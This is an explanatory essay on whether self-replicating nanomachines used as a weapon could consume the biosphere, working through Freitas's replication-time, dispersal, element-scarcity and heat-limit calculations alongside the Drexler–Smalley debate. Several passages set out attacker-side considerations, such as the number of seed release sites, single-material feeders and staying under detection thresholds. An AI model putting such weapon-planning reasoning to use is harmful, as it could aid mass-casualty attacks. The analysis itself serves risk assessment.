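# Could a weapon made of self-replicating machines be stopped? Physical limits on global ecophagy and the case for active shields

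## What is a hostile self-replicating machine, and where does the worry come from?

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine that builds copies of itself from material and energy in its surroundings. Organisms already do this, as when a bacterium turns warm broth into more bacteria. Nobody has yet built a machine that can do it in the open, from whatever it finds. If a government or some other group built one and released it as a weapon, the attacker would have to manufacture only the first few units. The victim's forests, soil or factories would supply the material for the rest.

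Popular writers call the extreme case "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000) gave it the more exact name "global ecophagy", meaning that replicators consume the ecosystems of the whole Earth and turn biomass (the total mass of living things) into nanomass (the total mass of replicators). No such weapon exists, so there are no tests or incidents to study, and the evidence consists of calculations, arguments and comparisons with living replicators. These deserve different amounts of trust.

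### Growth by doubling

If a one-gram machine copies itself once a day and every copy does the same, the machines together weigh about a kilogram after 10 days, a tonne after 20 and a thousand tonnes after 30. If nothing stops them, they weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg by day 62, which is Freitas's estimate for all life on Earth, up from a thousandth of that ten days earlier. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made the same point about factories in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), saying that one factory that copies itself in a day could yield a billion in a month.

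In symbols, M = M₀ · exp(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass, t the elapsed time and τ the replication time. The population doubles every 0.69τ, so the machine in the example has a τ of about 1.44 days. The starting mass matters much less than the replication time. An attacker who starts with a kilogram instead of a gram saves only ten of the 62 days, while one who halves τ saves 31. The formula holds only while every copy has enough raw material, energy and room to spread and can get rid of its waste heat, and no population meets those conditions for long.

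### From von Neumann to Drexler

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, copy itself. Taylor and Dorin, in their history of self-replicators, date his theory to 1948. Such a machine seems to need a complete plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this problem by using one description twice, much as cells use DNA. A constructor first reads the description as instructions and builds a new machine. A copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate.

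The physicist Freeman Dyson (1972) based a forecast on the theory in *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, a lecture at Birkbeck College in London. He imagined a single "egg machine" that would grow, with the right program, into an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. "Used unwisely," Dyson warned, the technology "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster". He did not describe the disaster, and he assumed that the programs would always stay under human control. He also thought that people might strictly limit such machines on Earth and let them multiply on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, where they could live on sunlight and rock. The machines he imagined were large, not microscopic, and made of iron, aluminium and silicon.

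In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler scaled the idea of a replicator down to the size of a germ. He proposed "assemblers", molecular devices that would build objects, including more assemblers, by placing molecules one at a time under mechanical control. This idea is now called atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler argued that evolution has tied life to DNA, RNA and ribosomes, but engineers could use better parts, so their replicators could beat organisms just as transistor computers beat those made of vacuum tubes.

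From this he drew two warnings. Artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, could out-compete real plants and crowd the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like blowing pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The two warnings, usually quoted together, describe different processes. The plants would win by taking the light, so sunlight limits how fast they could grow. The bacteria are the faster threat because they would eat what is already there and use energy that living things have stored over years. Drexler's chapter gives no calculation for the "matter of days". He argues from analogy, and the comparison with transistors reasonably supports the claim that replicators could win, but it is little help in estimating how long that would take.

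In the same chapter, Drexler warned not only of runaway machines but also of states using replicators to wage "a sort of germ warfare" with programmable germs. He pointed out that devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would take rare isotopes and a great deal of hardware, whereas a single speck of ordinary elements would be enough to start doing it with replicators.

He proposed an active shield, a standing system of machines that would watch for hostile replicators and attack them automatically, somewhat as white blood cells attack germs. He conceded that the weapon would probably come first, since a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it. His confidence in the shield also depended partly on his expectation that one leading power, or group of powers, would get so far ahead that any later attacker would have only what it could gather in secret on protected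 territory. He did not forecast the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers that both have assemblers, saying only that it would be hard to predict.

### An accident, an escaped factory and a weapon

People now use "grey goo" to mean three quite different events, and much of the reassurance from experts applies to only one of them.

In the accident scenario, a useful replicator escapes or mutates and consumes everything. Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought this scenario to a wide audience in *Wired*, writing that grey goo "could stem from a simple laboratory accident". (Freitas attributes that sentence to Drexler, but Joy wrote it.) Drexler had also warned of accidents, and he explained in the same chapter how to prevent them. Designers can fit a replicator with a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin"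 that exists only in the laboratory. Mutation is unlikely to defeat these safeguards. Most computer programs fail when changed at random, so machines that run on such programs would have little useful variation to evolve with.

Freitas later wrote that a machine able to digest living matter of every kind would need "exquisite attention to numerous complex specifications", and he judged it highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. Phoenix told GiveWell that such a machine would need a miniature mobile factory, a mobile processor for feedstock, a small and efficient computer for each machine, equipment to harvest materials, and a body too small for anyone to clean up easily. It is hard to see how an engineer would combine all of these in one device by mistake.

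Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarised a paper that he and Phoenix had just published on manufacturing without free-living replicators. They concluded that a desktop factory with its parts fixed in place, about as mobile as a printer, is a better design than a swarm because it is simpler and more efficient. So nobody has a reason to do the hard work of building something like a runaway replicator. Drexler (2006) wrote in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, "There is simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines." The difficulty and the lack of motive together make a strong case against an accidental runaway.

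These arguments are weaker against an escaped industrial system, which people design to multiply and gather its own raw materials but then cannot stop. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, quote Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), in which automatic factories go on stripping the planet after a war because the survivors cannot tell them it is over. Dyson's egg machine, left to grow, would be a more realistic example. Such machines could be the size of trucks and consume no living things, and people would have an obvious motive to build them, since they would mine and manufacture at almost no cost. Safety then depends on keeping control of them. Freitas and Merkle favour machines that can copy themselves only while they receive instructions broadcast from outside, or only with an artificial ingredient that is not found in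 nature.

Most of these arguments are reversed for a weapon, because its builder wants it to forage, survive in the wild and be hard to clean up. The engineering is no easier, but a capable state could deliberately overcome difficulties that rule out an accident. The safeguards are all design choices, so a weapon's builder can leave them out. Freitas and Merkle both helped draft guidelines for the Foresight Institute, an organisation that Drexler founded to prepare society for such technologies. The first of the guidelines' development principles is that artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment. One proposed incentive for compliance is a discount on insurance, which is unlikely to influence a state preparing for war.

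Drexler and Phoenix never extended their reassurance to deliberate use. The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote, treats accidents as manageable and abuse as "the far greater problem". In 2004 Drexler still held that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, and he thought the main danger was what people choose to do with powerful technologies amid economic and strategic competition. Phoenix thought someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually.

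Phoenix also gave what may be the best reason to doubt that a state would build self-replicating weapons. A country with atomically precise factories could make conventional weapons at an exponential rate, along with new ones such as mosquito-like machines that inject poison, and none of these would need to copy themselves in the field. He expected such dangers well before grey goo became realistic. But a factory stays in one place, where an enemy can bomb it, while a replicator needs only a small seed on the enemy's territory. That could be worth the extra engineering for some attackers, particularly one that expects to lose its factories early.

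### Why talks might fail, and what that could cost

A bargaining failure is a conflict that happens although some agreement would have left every party better off. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute a territory, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 50 per cent of the territory to the stronger state and 30 per cent to the weaker, so any settlement that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 per cent leaves both better off than war. One reason states still fail to settle is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve best and gains by exaggerating them, so a true claim sounds like a bluff. Another reason is that a state cannot always bind itself to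 keep a promise. If it expects to be far stronger next year, it cannot guarantee that it will be gentle then, and its rival may prefer to fight now.

Replicators would worsen both problems. Drexler argued in 1986 that ordinary inspection could not verify a ban on microscopic machines, and that with fast replicators "a lag of a single day could be fatal". According to GiveWell's notes, Phoenix similarly feared that one country might attack another merely to stop it from acquiring the technology.

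The harm from failing to reach an agreement depends on the worst weapon that either side can use. If that weapon takes years to work and defenders can halt it partway, the loss is limited to what it has destroyed by then, and the parties can resume negotiating in the meantime. If it finishes in an afternoon, they lose everything they were negotiating over and much else besides. A terrible weapon widens the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war, provided that it would also hurt its user. But if the weapon is both fast and unstoppable, striking first is an advantage, so neither side can safely rely on the other's promise to wait.

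### Freitas's two claims

Freitas was a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, when he quantified the threat in April 2000. The first reference in his paper is Joy's essay, published the same month. Joy had reread *Engines of Creation* after more than ten years, found some of Drexler's safeguards naive, and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". That breakthrough did not happen in those 20 years. Freitas replied that nobody had yet systematically assessed the risk, and offered a first attempt.

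Freitas's first claim is that physics limits the speed of ecophagy. The smallest plausible replicator, which would copy itself in about 100 seconds, could in theory convert the biosphere in about 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. But building each kilogram of replicators gives off waste heat, which the Earth can radiate away only so fast. Assuming 100 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas found that an ecophagy slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take around 20 months. A faster one would generate more heat and be easier to detect.

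The second claim is that watchful defenders would therefore have time to respond. All the scenarios Freitas examined "appear to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring", followed by an effective defence. Unlike the heat calculation, which anyone can redo with better inputs, this claim depends on somebody having paid for the satellites and built the defensive machines beforehand. Freitas knew this, and recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, a long-term research programme on countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves.

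He set deliberate attacks apart as "more difficult scenarios" and left a complete analysis of them to others. They are more difficult because an attacker who only wants to kill can stop the copying long before the end of the 20 months he estimated it would take to turn the whole biosphere into machines.

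## How fast could such a machine copy itself, if it can be built at all?

Nobody has shown that engineers could use stiff materials such as diamond to build a replicator that copies itself faster than bacteria do and feeds on more things. The most alarming figures for ecophagy assume such a machine, so we need to ask whether it can be built before asking how fast it could copy itself.

### The case for molecular machinery

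Drexler set out the engineering case in *Nanosystems* (1992). He restated it in an exchange of letters with a sceptical chemist, Richard Smalley, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to meet in the right way. Drexler proposed bringing them together with tiny mechanical arms. An arm could press two molecules together repeatedly at the same spot and angle until they react, and keep both away from anything else they might react with. He calculated that, for well-chosen molecules, an arm could complete about a million such steps a second and make mistakes as rarely as the switches in a computer.

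Such a machine could copy itself quickly because its parts would be so small. An arm whose tip moves at one centimetre a second crosses ten nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) in a millionth of a second. If all the moving parts of a factory were shrunk to a millionth of their length and still moved at the same speed, they could repeat their motions a million times as often, and each kilogram of factory would produce a million times as much.

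Biology supplies the best evidence that machinery on this scale can work. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, join amino acids one at a time in the order genes specify. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, treat them as a proof of principle, but state that atomically precise manufacturing does not exist and may not be feasible. Richard Jones, a physicist and one of Drexler's most careful critics, wrote in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) that the argument from cell biology was Drexler's most compelling. But ribosomes only show that soft, wet machines can build other soft, wet machines, whereas the machines Drexler proposed would be hard and dry.

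Drexler was also defending a factory with its parts fixed in place, so even if he was completely right in this debate, that would not prove that a foraging weapon could be built.

### Smalley, Jones and the forum critics

Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in 2001 that a device placing atoms one by one would need several fingers around each reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed fingers. His assemblers' arms would hold whole molecules, and the bonds inside each molecule would keep its atoms in place.

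Smalley's next objection was better. He agreed that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said it will usually be the wrong one, and he expected the reactions that simple pushing can control to form "a very, very short list". Guiding a complicated reaction takes something very like an enzyme, a large and precisely shaped group of atoms around the reacting molecules, and the enzymes we know work only in water. A machine that depends on water can make roughly what living things make, and a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

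Jones (2005), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, raised more specific problems. Drexler's gears and bearings are small clusters of atoms with a lot of surface for their size, and surfaces often rearrange into structures the designer did not intend. Some small diamond clusters, for example, form an outer layer of graphite. Heat also makes every part flex constantly, which is a problem for machinery that must fit closely. Researchers who have simulated sliding diamond surfaces in detail have found much more friction than *Nanosystems* estimates.

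For a weapon, the most serious of Jones's challenges is the intake. Dry machinery needs an extreme vacuum, because stray molecules would stick to its working parts and damage them. But it must also take in raw material, so it needs a gate that admits the right molecule and almost never lets in water or oxygen. Cells have such gates, but theirs are flexible and often let in the wrong molecule. Jones found only a rough sketch of a rigid one in *Nanosystems*. A weapon that foraged for raw material would also have to operate its gate in mud, sap and blood, whereas a factory could buy purified chemicals.

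In a comment under his list, Jones wrote that, as referee of an imaginary $50 million programme, he would reject it but award $2 million for preliminary studies. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group around Freitas and Merkle that hoped to build a working molecular factory, added his criticisms to its own list of unsolved problems, which it described as lengthy and almost certainly incomplete.

Critics on technical forums have since gone further and argued that grey goo could do no better than bacteria. They say a machine needs parts that change shape, as enzymes do, to pick one molecule out of a mixture or to use the energy of one reaction to drive another. At ordinary temperatures such parts shake violently, so a rigid arm that carries one cannot place anything precisely. A machine that uses enzymes also needs water for them to work in and ribosomes to make them, which in the critics'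 view would make it essentially a bacterium with no use for rigid arms. The critics add that if a stiffer or drier design had any advantage, some organism would probably have evolved it.

The evolutionary point is weaker, since evolution can reach only designs that are useful at every step. The chemical argument is harder to dismiss, but forum commenters pointed out that it relies on a long series of claims about what chemistry cannot do, many of them made without calculations to counter those in *Nanosystems*. That argument counts heavily against dry diamond machines operating in the open, but it does not rule out every artificial replicator that might outgrow a bacterium.

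### What laboratories have achieved

The Nanofactory Collaboration made the most direct attempt to settle by experiment whether such a machine can be built, but it did not get far. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist, traces the history of the project, which had hoped to be assembling complex structures in parallel by 2023 and selling factories by 2030. Its publications were all theoretical. In one simulation, the best tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond pulled them away again in four attempts out of five, although it succeeded every time in a later, more detailed simulation.

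Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty, a sceptic at the University of Nottingham. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had a few poorly resolved images of the surface and no way to check whether it had placed an atom there. It then moved to silicon, where it used mechanical force to operate a tiny switch. Because this involved no enzyme or water, it is evidence against Smalley's strongest claim, but it adds only one entry to his short list. Moriarty told the physicist in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe, a fine-tipped instrument that can push single atoms around, to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

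Work with softer materials has made more progress. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Jones was more optimistic about routes that start from molecules such as DNA, and Drexler agreed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that chemists can design DNA strands that fold themselves into boxes, gears and rotors, and can make a trillion copies of a shape in one small batch. Other groups build silicon circuit parts with atomic precision. The survey describes scaling up as a huge barrier, because the number of possible failures grows with the size of the product. None of these products copies itself, and a chemist has to supply the DNA strands for each new batch. Any replicator that came out of this work would probably resemble an engineered microbe more than the machine in *Nanosystems*.

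In July 2026 molecular nanotechnology was still a topic for futurists. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) groups it with near-light-speed spacecraft and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. The essay responds to forecasts like that of AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop such technologies within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the course of AI, finds it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but objects that almost nobody has worked out how hard these technologies are to develop.

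Epoch AI therefore calls for worked engineering estimates. A researcher would define one technology concretely, state what AI to assume (how many workers, how fast, and with what equipment to act on the physical world), and calculate how long development would take. Epoch AI knew of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of solar power built by robot labour. It defends the method with past successes, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, but admits that it selected these cases to make its point. To get around the difficulty of predicting a superintelligence, it suggests considering a billion AIs that merely match the best human experts. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then smarter ones surely could too.

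Without such estimates, people are guessing. The computational physicist guessed in 2023 that Drexler-style factories would take at least 60 years at the rate of research at the time, if they ever came. AI has become far more capable since, but the physicist expected a limited speed-up mainly because somebody still has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. A commenter replied that a million superintelligences with a cooperative country at their disposal could do all that quickly, and put the chance of a very powerful self-copying factory at about 50 per cent, but only about 5 per cent for one made of diamond-like material. The physicist agreed that diamond was unlikely, but was more than 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible in some material, though he had no idea how much more impressive.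 Both think that better replicators than bacteria can probably exist, but they disagree about how soon anyone could make one.

### From one machine to a quadrillion kilograms

Freitas starts with an arm designed by Drexler, which contains about four million atoms and performs a million operations a second. He estimates that the smallest self-sufficient replicator, with two such arms and a simple computer, would need about 70 million atoms. It would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, roughly as much as the smallest cells that biologists think could live independently. From this he estimates a replication time τ of about 100 seconds. He does not show his arithmetic, but two arms that each place a million atoms a second would place 70 million in 35 seconds, leaving a margin of 65 seconds for everything else.

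Diamond-like machines would consist largely of carbon, which makes up about 23 per cent of living matter by weight. Freitas's 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of life could therefore become about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. Rearranging the growth formula M = M₀ · exp(t/τ) gives the time to get there from a single machine:

t = τ · ln(M/M₀) = τ · ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 76τ

That is about 109 doublings. With a τ of 100 seconds, they take 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. The formula assumes that every new part starts work as soon as it is ready. If a copy has to be complete before it can build anything, the population doubles only every 100 seconds and the total rises to about three hours. Freitas's round figure of 10,000 seconds falls between these two results.

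Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut τ to one second and the total to 76 seconds, but Freitas thinks this is probably unachievable. Faster arms give off much more heat, and hot machinery makes more errors. He cites Drexler's calculation that a tiny force sensor would give a false reading 0.2 per cent of the time near room temperature, 3 per cent at about 230°C and 16 per cent at about 730°C. Even at the lowest rate, the machine would make 140,000 errors per copy if each of 70 million placements depended on one such reading.

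Drexler estimated that a general manufacturing system, which can make many products besides itself, would take about 1,000 seconds to produce its own mass. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) gives about 600 seconds as the fastest doubling time observed in bacteria, for the species *Vibrio natriegens*. The table compares all these times, and its last column shows how long 76τ would be if nothing interfered.

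| Replicator | τ | Doubling time | 76τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest replicator, improbably fast arms (Freitas) | 1 s | 0.7 s | 76 seconds |
| Smallest replicator (Freitas) | 100 s | 69 s | 2 hours |
| *Vibrio natriegens* (Mehta and Kondev) | 870 s | 600 s | 18 hours |
| General manufacturing system (Drexler) | 1,000 s | 690 s | 21 hours |
| *E. coli* in rich broth (Mehta and Kondev) | 1,700 s | 1,200 s | 37 hours |

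On these figures, Drexler's general system copies itself slightly more slowly than the fastest bacterium, and only the stripped-down replicator is clearly faster. The last column shows what copying speed alone would permit, so it is not a forecast. At its top speed *Vibrio natriegens* could turn the world into copies of itself in 18 hours, but it never has, because it soon runs out of the conditions it needs.

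The advantage of the smallest replicator depends almost entirely on the speed of its arms. The fastest known ribosomes add about 20 amino acids a second, and a bacterium compensates by running thousands at once. The replicator would have only two arms, each supposedly making a million moves a second. If those arms moved only as fast as a ribosome and added one atom per move, a copy would take 20 days and the 76τ would take about four years. The two-hour figure is therefore only as reliable as Drexler's calculation of how fast an arm can drive a reaction, which no experiment has come close to testing on a complete machine.

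### A minimum from the constants of physics

Mehta and Kondev, both physicists, tried to find out how fast any replicator based on chemistry could copy itself, starting from constants such as the mass and charge of the electron. They imagine the fastest possible organism as one in which every molecule builds a copy of itself. Its minimum doubling time is then the number of bonds that a molecule must form, N, divided by the fastest rate at which it can form them:

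T = N / (k₀ · exp(−ΔE/k_BT))

Here k₀ is the number of times per second that the right building block bumps into the right place. For amino acids in the crowded water of a cell, it is at most about two billion. Most of these collisions don't form a bond, because the molecules must first stretch or bend their existing bonds, which takes an amount of energy called the activation barrier, ΔE. The typical energy of heat motion, k_BT, is about 0.027 electronvolts (eV) at body temperature. A collision succeeds only if it happens to have enough energy to get over the barrier, and the odds fall exponentially as the barrier rises. About one collision in three million succeeds with a barrier of 0.4 eV, and fewer than one in a hundred million with a barrier of 0.5 eV.

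Mehta and Kondev count 7,400 bonds in the proteins of a ribosome and obtain a minimum doubling time of about 10 seconds for a barrier of 0.4 eV, 480 seconds for 0.5 eV and 10¹¹ seconds, or some 3,000 years, for 1 eV. All these barriers are within the range of common reactions. Each extra 0.1 eV multiplies the time by about forty, so the constants of physics alone do not determine whether a replicator would grow faster than any bacterium or hardly at all. In the supplement to their paper, they count 400 bonds for a typical protein, which reduces the shortest doubling time to about one second.

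Freitas's 100 seconds falls well within this range and would correspond to a barrier of about 0.46 eV. Mehta and Kondev describe their result as a strong lower bound on doubling times, but their own data suggest that it is less firm than that. They report a barrier of 0.6 to 0.8 eV for joining amino acids in a ribosome. With those values, the formula gives a doubling time between about six hours and more than a year, yet *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in ten minutes. A likely reason is that a ribosome holds the two reactants side by side, which allows many more reaction attempts per second than if each one required a fresh collision.

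Drexler claims the same advantage for his arms. He argues in the letters Baum presented that an arm can line up two molecules so that they collide more than a trillion times a second, several hundred times the rate Mehta and Kondev allow for molecules drifting in water. Their calculation therefore does not rule out his machine, but it does show that every step in building a copy would need a reaction with a low energy barrier. Smalley doubted that enough such reactions exist.

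### Spreading out

A population can keep growing exponentially only if the new machines reach fresh material. If a colony feeds only at its edge, the machines in the middle have nothing to do, and growth falls from exponential to something much slower, such as the square of the elapsed time. Freitas estimates the least time that replicators would need to cover the planet as

t ≥ (1/v) · √(4πR²/N)

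where R is the radius of the Earth, v the speed at which the replicators travel and N the number of evenly spaced places from which they start. The square root is simply the width of the patch of the Earth's surface that each starting group has to cover. For v he takes 10 metres a second, which is about the average speed of the wind and also close to the fastest that so small a machine could fly under its own power, since air is as thick as syrup to an object of that size.

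| Release sites | Distance between neighbours | Minimum time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km | 30 days |
| 100 | 2,000 km | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 200 km | 6 hours |
| 1 million | 20 km | 40 minutes |
| 100 million | 2 km | 200 seconds |

With a single release site, travel limits the 100-second replicator far more than copying does, since travel takes 30 days and copying takes two hours. Using a hundred times as many sites cuts the travel time by a factor of ten. At roughly 90,000 sites, about 75 km apart, travel and copying take equally long, and adding more sites saves little time. For a machine with a τ of 1,000 seconds, the two times are equal at about 900 sites. Freitas concludes that distance alone would not prevent a very fast ecophagy, because an attacker could use aircraft to distribute the starting machines.

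Real times would be longer than these minimums. The wind does not blow outward from a release point in every direction at once, and machines that cannot fly would travel far more slowly. The oceans also cover 70 per cent of the planet but hold only 0.02 per cent of its biomass, by Freitas's figures, so replicators that spread evenly would mostly land where there is little biomass to consume. But the formula mainly shifts the difficulty from the machine to the attacker, who would have to place tens of thousands of seeds around the world unnoticed.

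### Running short of sulphur

A replicator must also find every element it contains. Freitas compared the composition of some early designs for molecular machine parts with that of the human body, which represented living matter, and the Earth's crust, which represented soil and rock. For each element, he divided its share in the machine by its share in whichever source is richer in it. A result of 10 means that the machine must process ten kilograms of material to collect enough of that element for one kilogram of itself, and he assumed that copying would then take up to ten times as long.

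Oxygen and hydrogen cause no delay, and carbon at most a threefold one. Nitrogen could slow copying by a factor of 3 to 19, phosphorus by up to 13 and fluorine by up to 26. Sulphur, the scarcest, could slow it by a factor of 19 to 41, because the designs are 4 to 8 per cent sulphur and the body only 0.2 per cent. In the worst case, τ rises from 100 seconds to 4,100, and 76τ from two hours to three and a half days. Living matter on Earth also contains only enough sulphur for about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ kg of the most sulphur-rich design, a tenth of what its carbon would allow, so the machines would have to dig for the rest.

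Estimates based on the human body understate the delay for a machine that eats trees. Most living matter on land is plants, and wood contains far less nitrogen and sulphur than flesh does. But an attacker need not use sulphur-rich parts. Freitas thinks that a careful choice of composition could remove most of the delay from nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine, and he says the sulphur figure applies to primitive designs. Still, living things have not escaped similar shortages in billions of years. A lack of iron, for example, limits plankton growth in much of the open ocean. Scarcity would probably slow a real replicator by a factor of between one and a few dozen. That matters a great deal if the attack would otherwise take hours, but much less if something else already stretches it to months.

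### Eating everything

All the fast doubling times measured in biology come from well-fed bacteria. *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes in a rich broth that contains ready-made amino acids, which the cell mainly has to link together. Mehta and Kondev estimate that a cell without this supply has to form about ten times as many bonds for each atom of new material. Energy can be an even tighter limit. Some microbes that live by oxidising ammonia take between a day and several months to double, and bacteria deep in the ocean crust take years because fuel reaches them so slowly. A replicator in a prepared bath would be supplied with pure ingredients and fuel, but outdoors it would first have to find them, break them down and sort them.

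Living matter is hard to use as food because it is so varied. Bacteria such as *Vibrio natriegens* can digest only certain kinds of it, within a narrow range of temperature and acidity. Wood, bone, fat and leaf wax each need different tools to break them down, and each yields a different mixture of fragments, most of them useless to a diamond-like machine. University of Toronto Magazine reports that Drexler and Phoenix gave this variety as a reason to doubt runaway replication in a 2004 paper, arguing that one replicator could not feed on all the chemicals in nature.

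Each extra tool makes the machine bigger and slower to copy. Freitas wrote that an omnivorous replicator could hardly be much simpler than his 70-million-atom machine, so the 100-second figure applies to about the simplest possible version. An ordinary bacterium weighs about 600 times as much and still cannot eat most of what surrounds it. If an omnivore had to be that heavy and still had only two arms, its τ would rise from 100 seconds to about 16 hours. More arms would recover some of the speed if the machine could supply them all with sorted parts and power.

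An attacker could avoid much of this difficulty by building machines that eat only one material. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple machines of this kind that eat something uniform and rich in energy, such as the tar in road surfaces. Waste heat limits a global ecophagy far more tightly than copying speed does.

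## How fast could the biosphere be consumed before heat becomes the limit?

The Earth radiates more heat into space as it warms. The highest temperature the attacker is willing to accept therefore limits how much waste heat the machines can produce per second, and so how fast they can multiply. Freitas calls this heat limit the "ecophagic thermal pollution limit" and bases his figure of 20 months on it.

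### Balancing the heat

When the Earth's temperature is steady, the heat arriving at the surface equals the heat leaving it:

waste heat + sunlight = 4πR² · ε · σ · T⁴

Here R is the radius of the Earth and T is its surface temperature in kelvins above absolute zero (0 °C is 273 K). The constant σ, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, sets how much each square metre of a perfect radiator emits at a given temperature, and the emissivity ε is the fraction of that amount the surface emits. Freitas takes ε as 0.97, the value for soot, so the right-hand side comes to 2.8 × 10⁷ · T⁴ watts. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, which alone would hold this simplified Earth at 281 K, or 8 °C.

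Now suppose that the machines have reached half their final number and each copies itself once more. If this last cycle releases E joules in t_last seconds, the waste heat is E/t_last watts. Putting that into the balance and rearranging gives

t_last = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ · T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

The denominator is the Earth's spare capacity for radiating heat. At 285 K, four degrees above the starting temperature, the Earth radiates 1.847 × 10¹⁷ watts. Sunlight accounts for all but 9.7 × 10¹⁵ watts of that, and the remainder is the most heat the replicators can release without pushing the temperature above 285 K.

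Freitas calculates E by multiplying the mass of all life, 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, by a dissipation of 100 megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg), which gives 5 × 10²³ joules. He therefore assumes that building a kilogram of replicators gives off about five times as much heat as burning a kilogram of wood, which releases about 19 MJ. Dividing E by 9.7 × 10¹⁵ watts gives 5.1 × 10⁷ seconds, or just under 20 months.

He repeated the sum for other temperatures and other levels of dissipation. These are the more useful of his results, converted from seconds:

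| Surface temperature | Last cycle at 100 MJ/kg | at 10 MJ/kg | at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 320 K (47°C) | 46 days | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 500 K (wood can ignite) | 3.5 days | 8 hours | 5 minutes |

The machines could probably survive more heat than the biomass they consume. Sapphire, which Freitas mentions as an alternative to diamond, softens only at about 2,070 K. But above the boiling point of water, the machines can no longer use any chemistry that needs a solution. Sugar starts to caramelize at 433 K, and at around 500 K forests may catch fire before the machines can consume them.

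### Twenty months and seven months

The 20-month estimate applies to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Freitas chose 4°C of warming because he judged it to be near the threshold at which climatologists would notice immediately.

His other timetable allows the Earth to reach 300 K and assumes the smallest replicator, with a replication time τ of 100 seconds. A kilogram of these machines working at full speed gives off 100 MJ every 100 seconds, or one megawatt. At 300 K the Earth can radiate about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts more than sunlight supplies, so at most 5 × 10¹⁰ kg of machines can work at full speed, which is only 0.001 per cent of Freitas's figure for the biomass. A single machine could multiply to that mass in under two hours if travel did not delay it.

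From then on growth is linear, because the Earth can shed only the heat from building about 500,000 tonnes of machines a second, however many machines there are. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas counts about 17 more doublings, which together take about twice as long as the last one. The last takes a little under four months, so the total is about seven months.

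The seven-month figure covers the whole heat-limited stage, but the 20-month figure covers only the last doubling. The whole stage would take more than three years in the attack at 285 K.

### Counting the biosphere once

Both timetables are much too long because Freitas assigned too much heat to the last cycle. The corrections below come from a recalculation and do not appear in his paper.

The machines double their mass in the last replication cycle, so they build only half of their final mass during it. Freitas labels the heat of this cycle "E_half" but calculates it from the whole biomass. When he doubles the time to cover the earlier cycles, he counts the biosphere twice. He also counts 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter, although only the carbon, 23 per cent of it, can end up in diamond-like machines.

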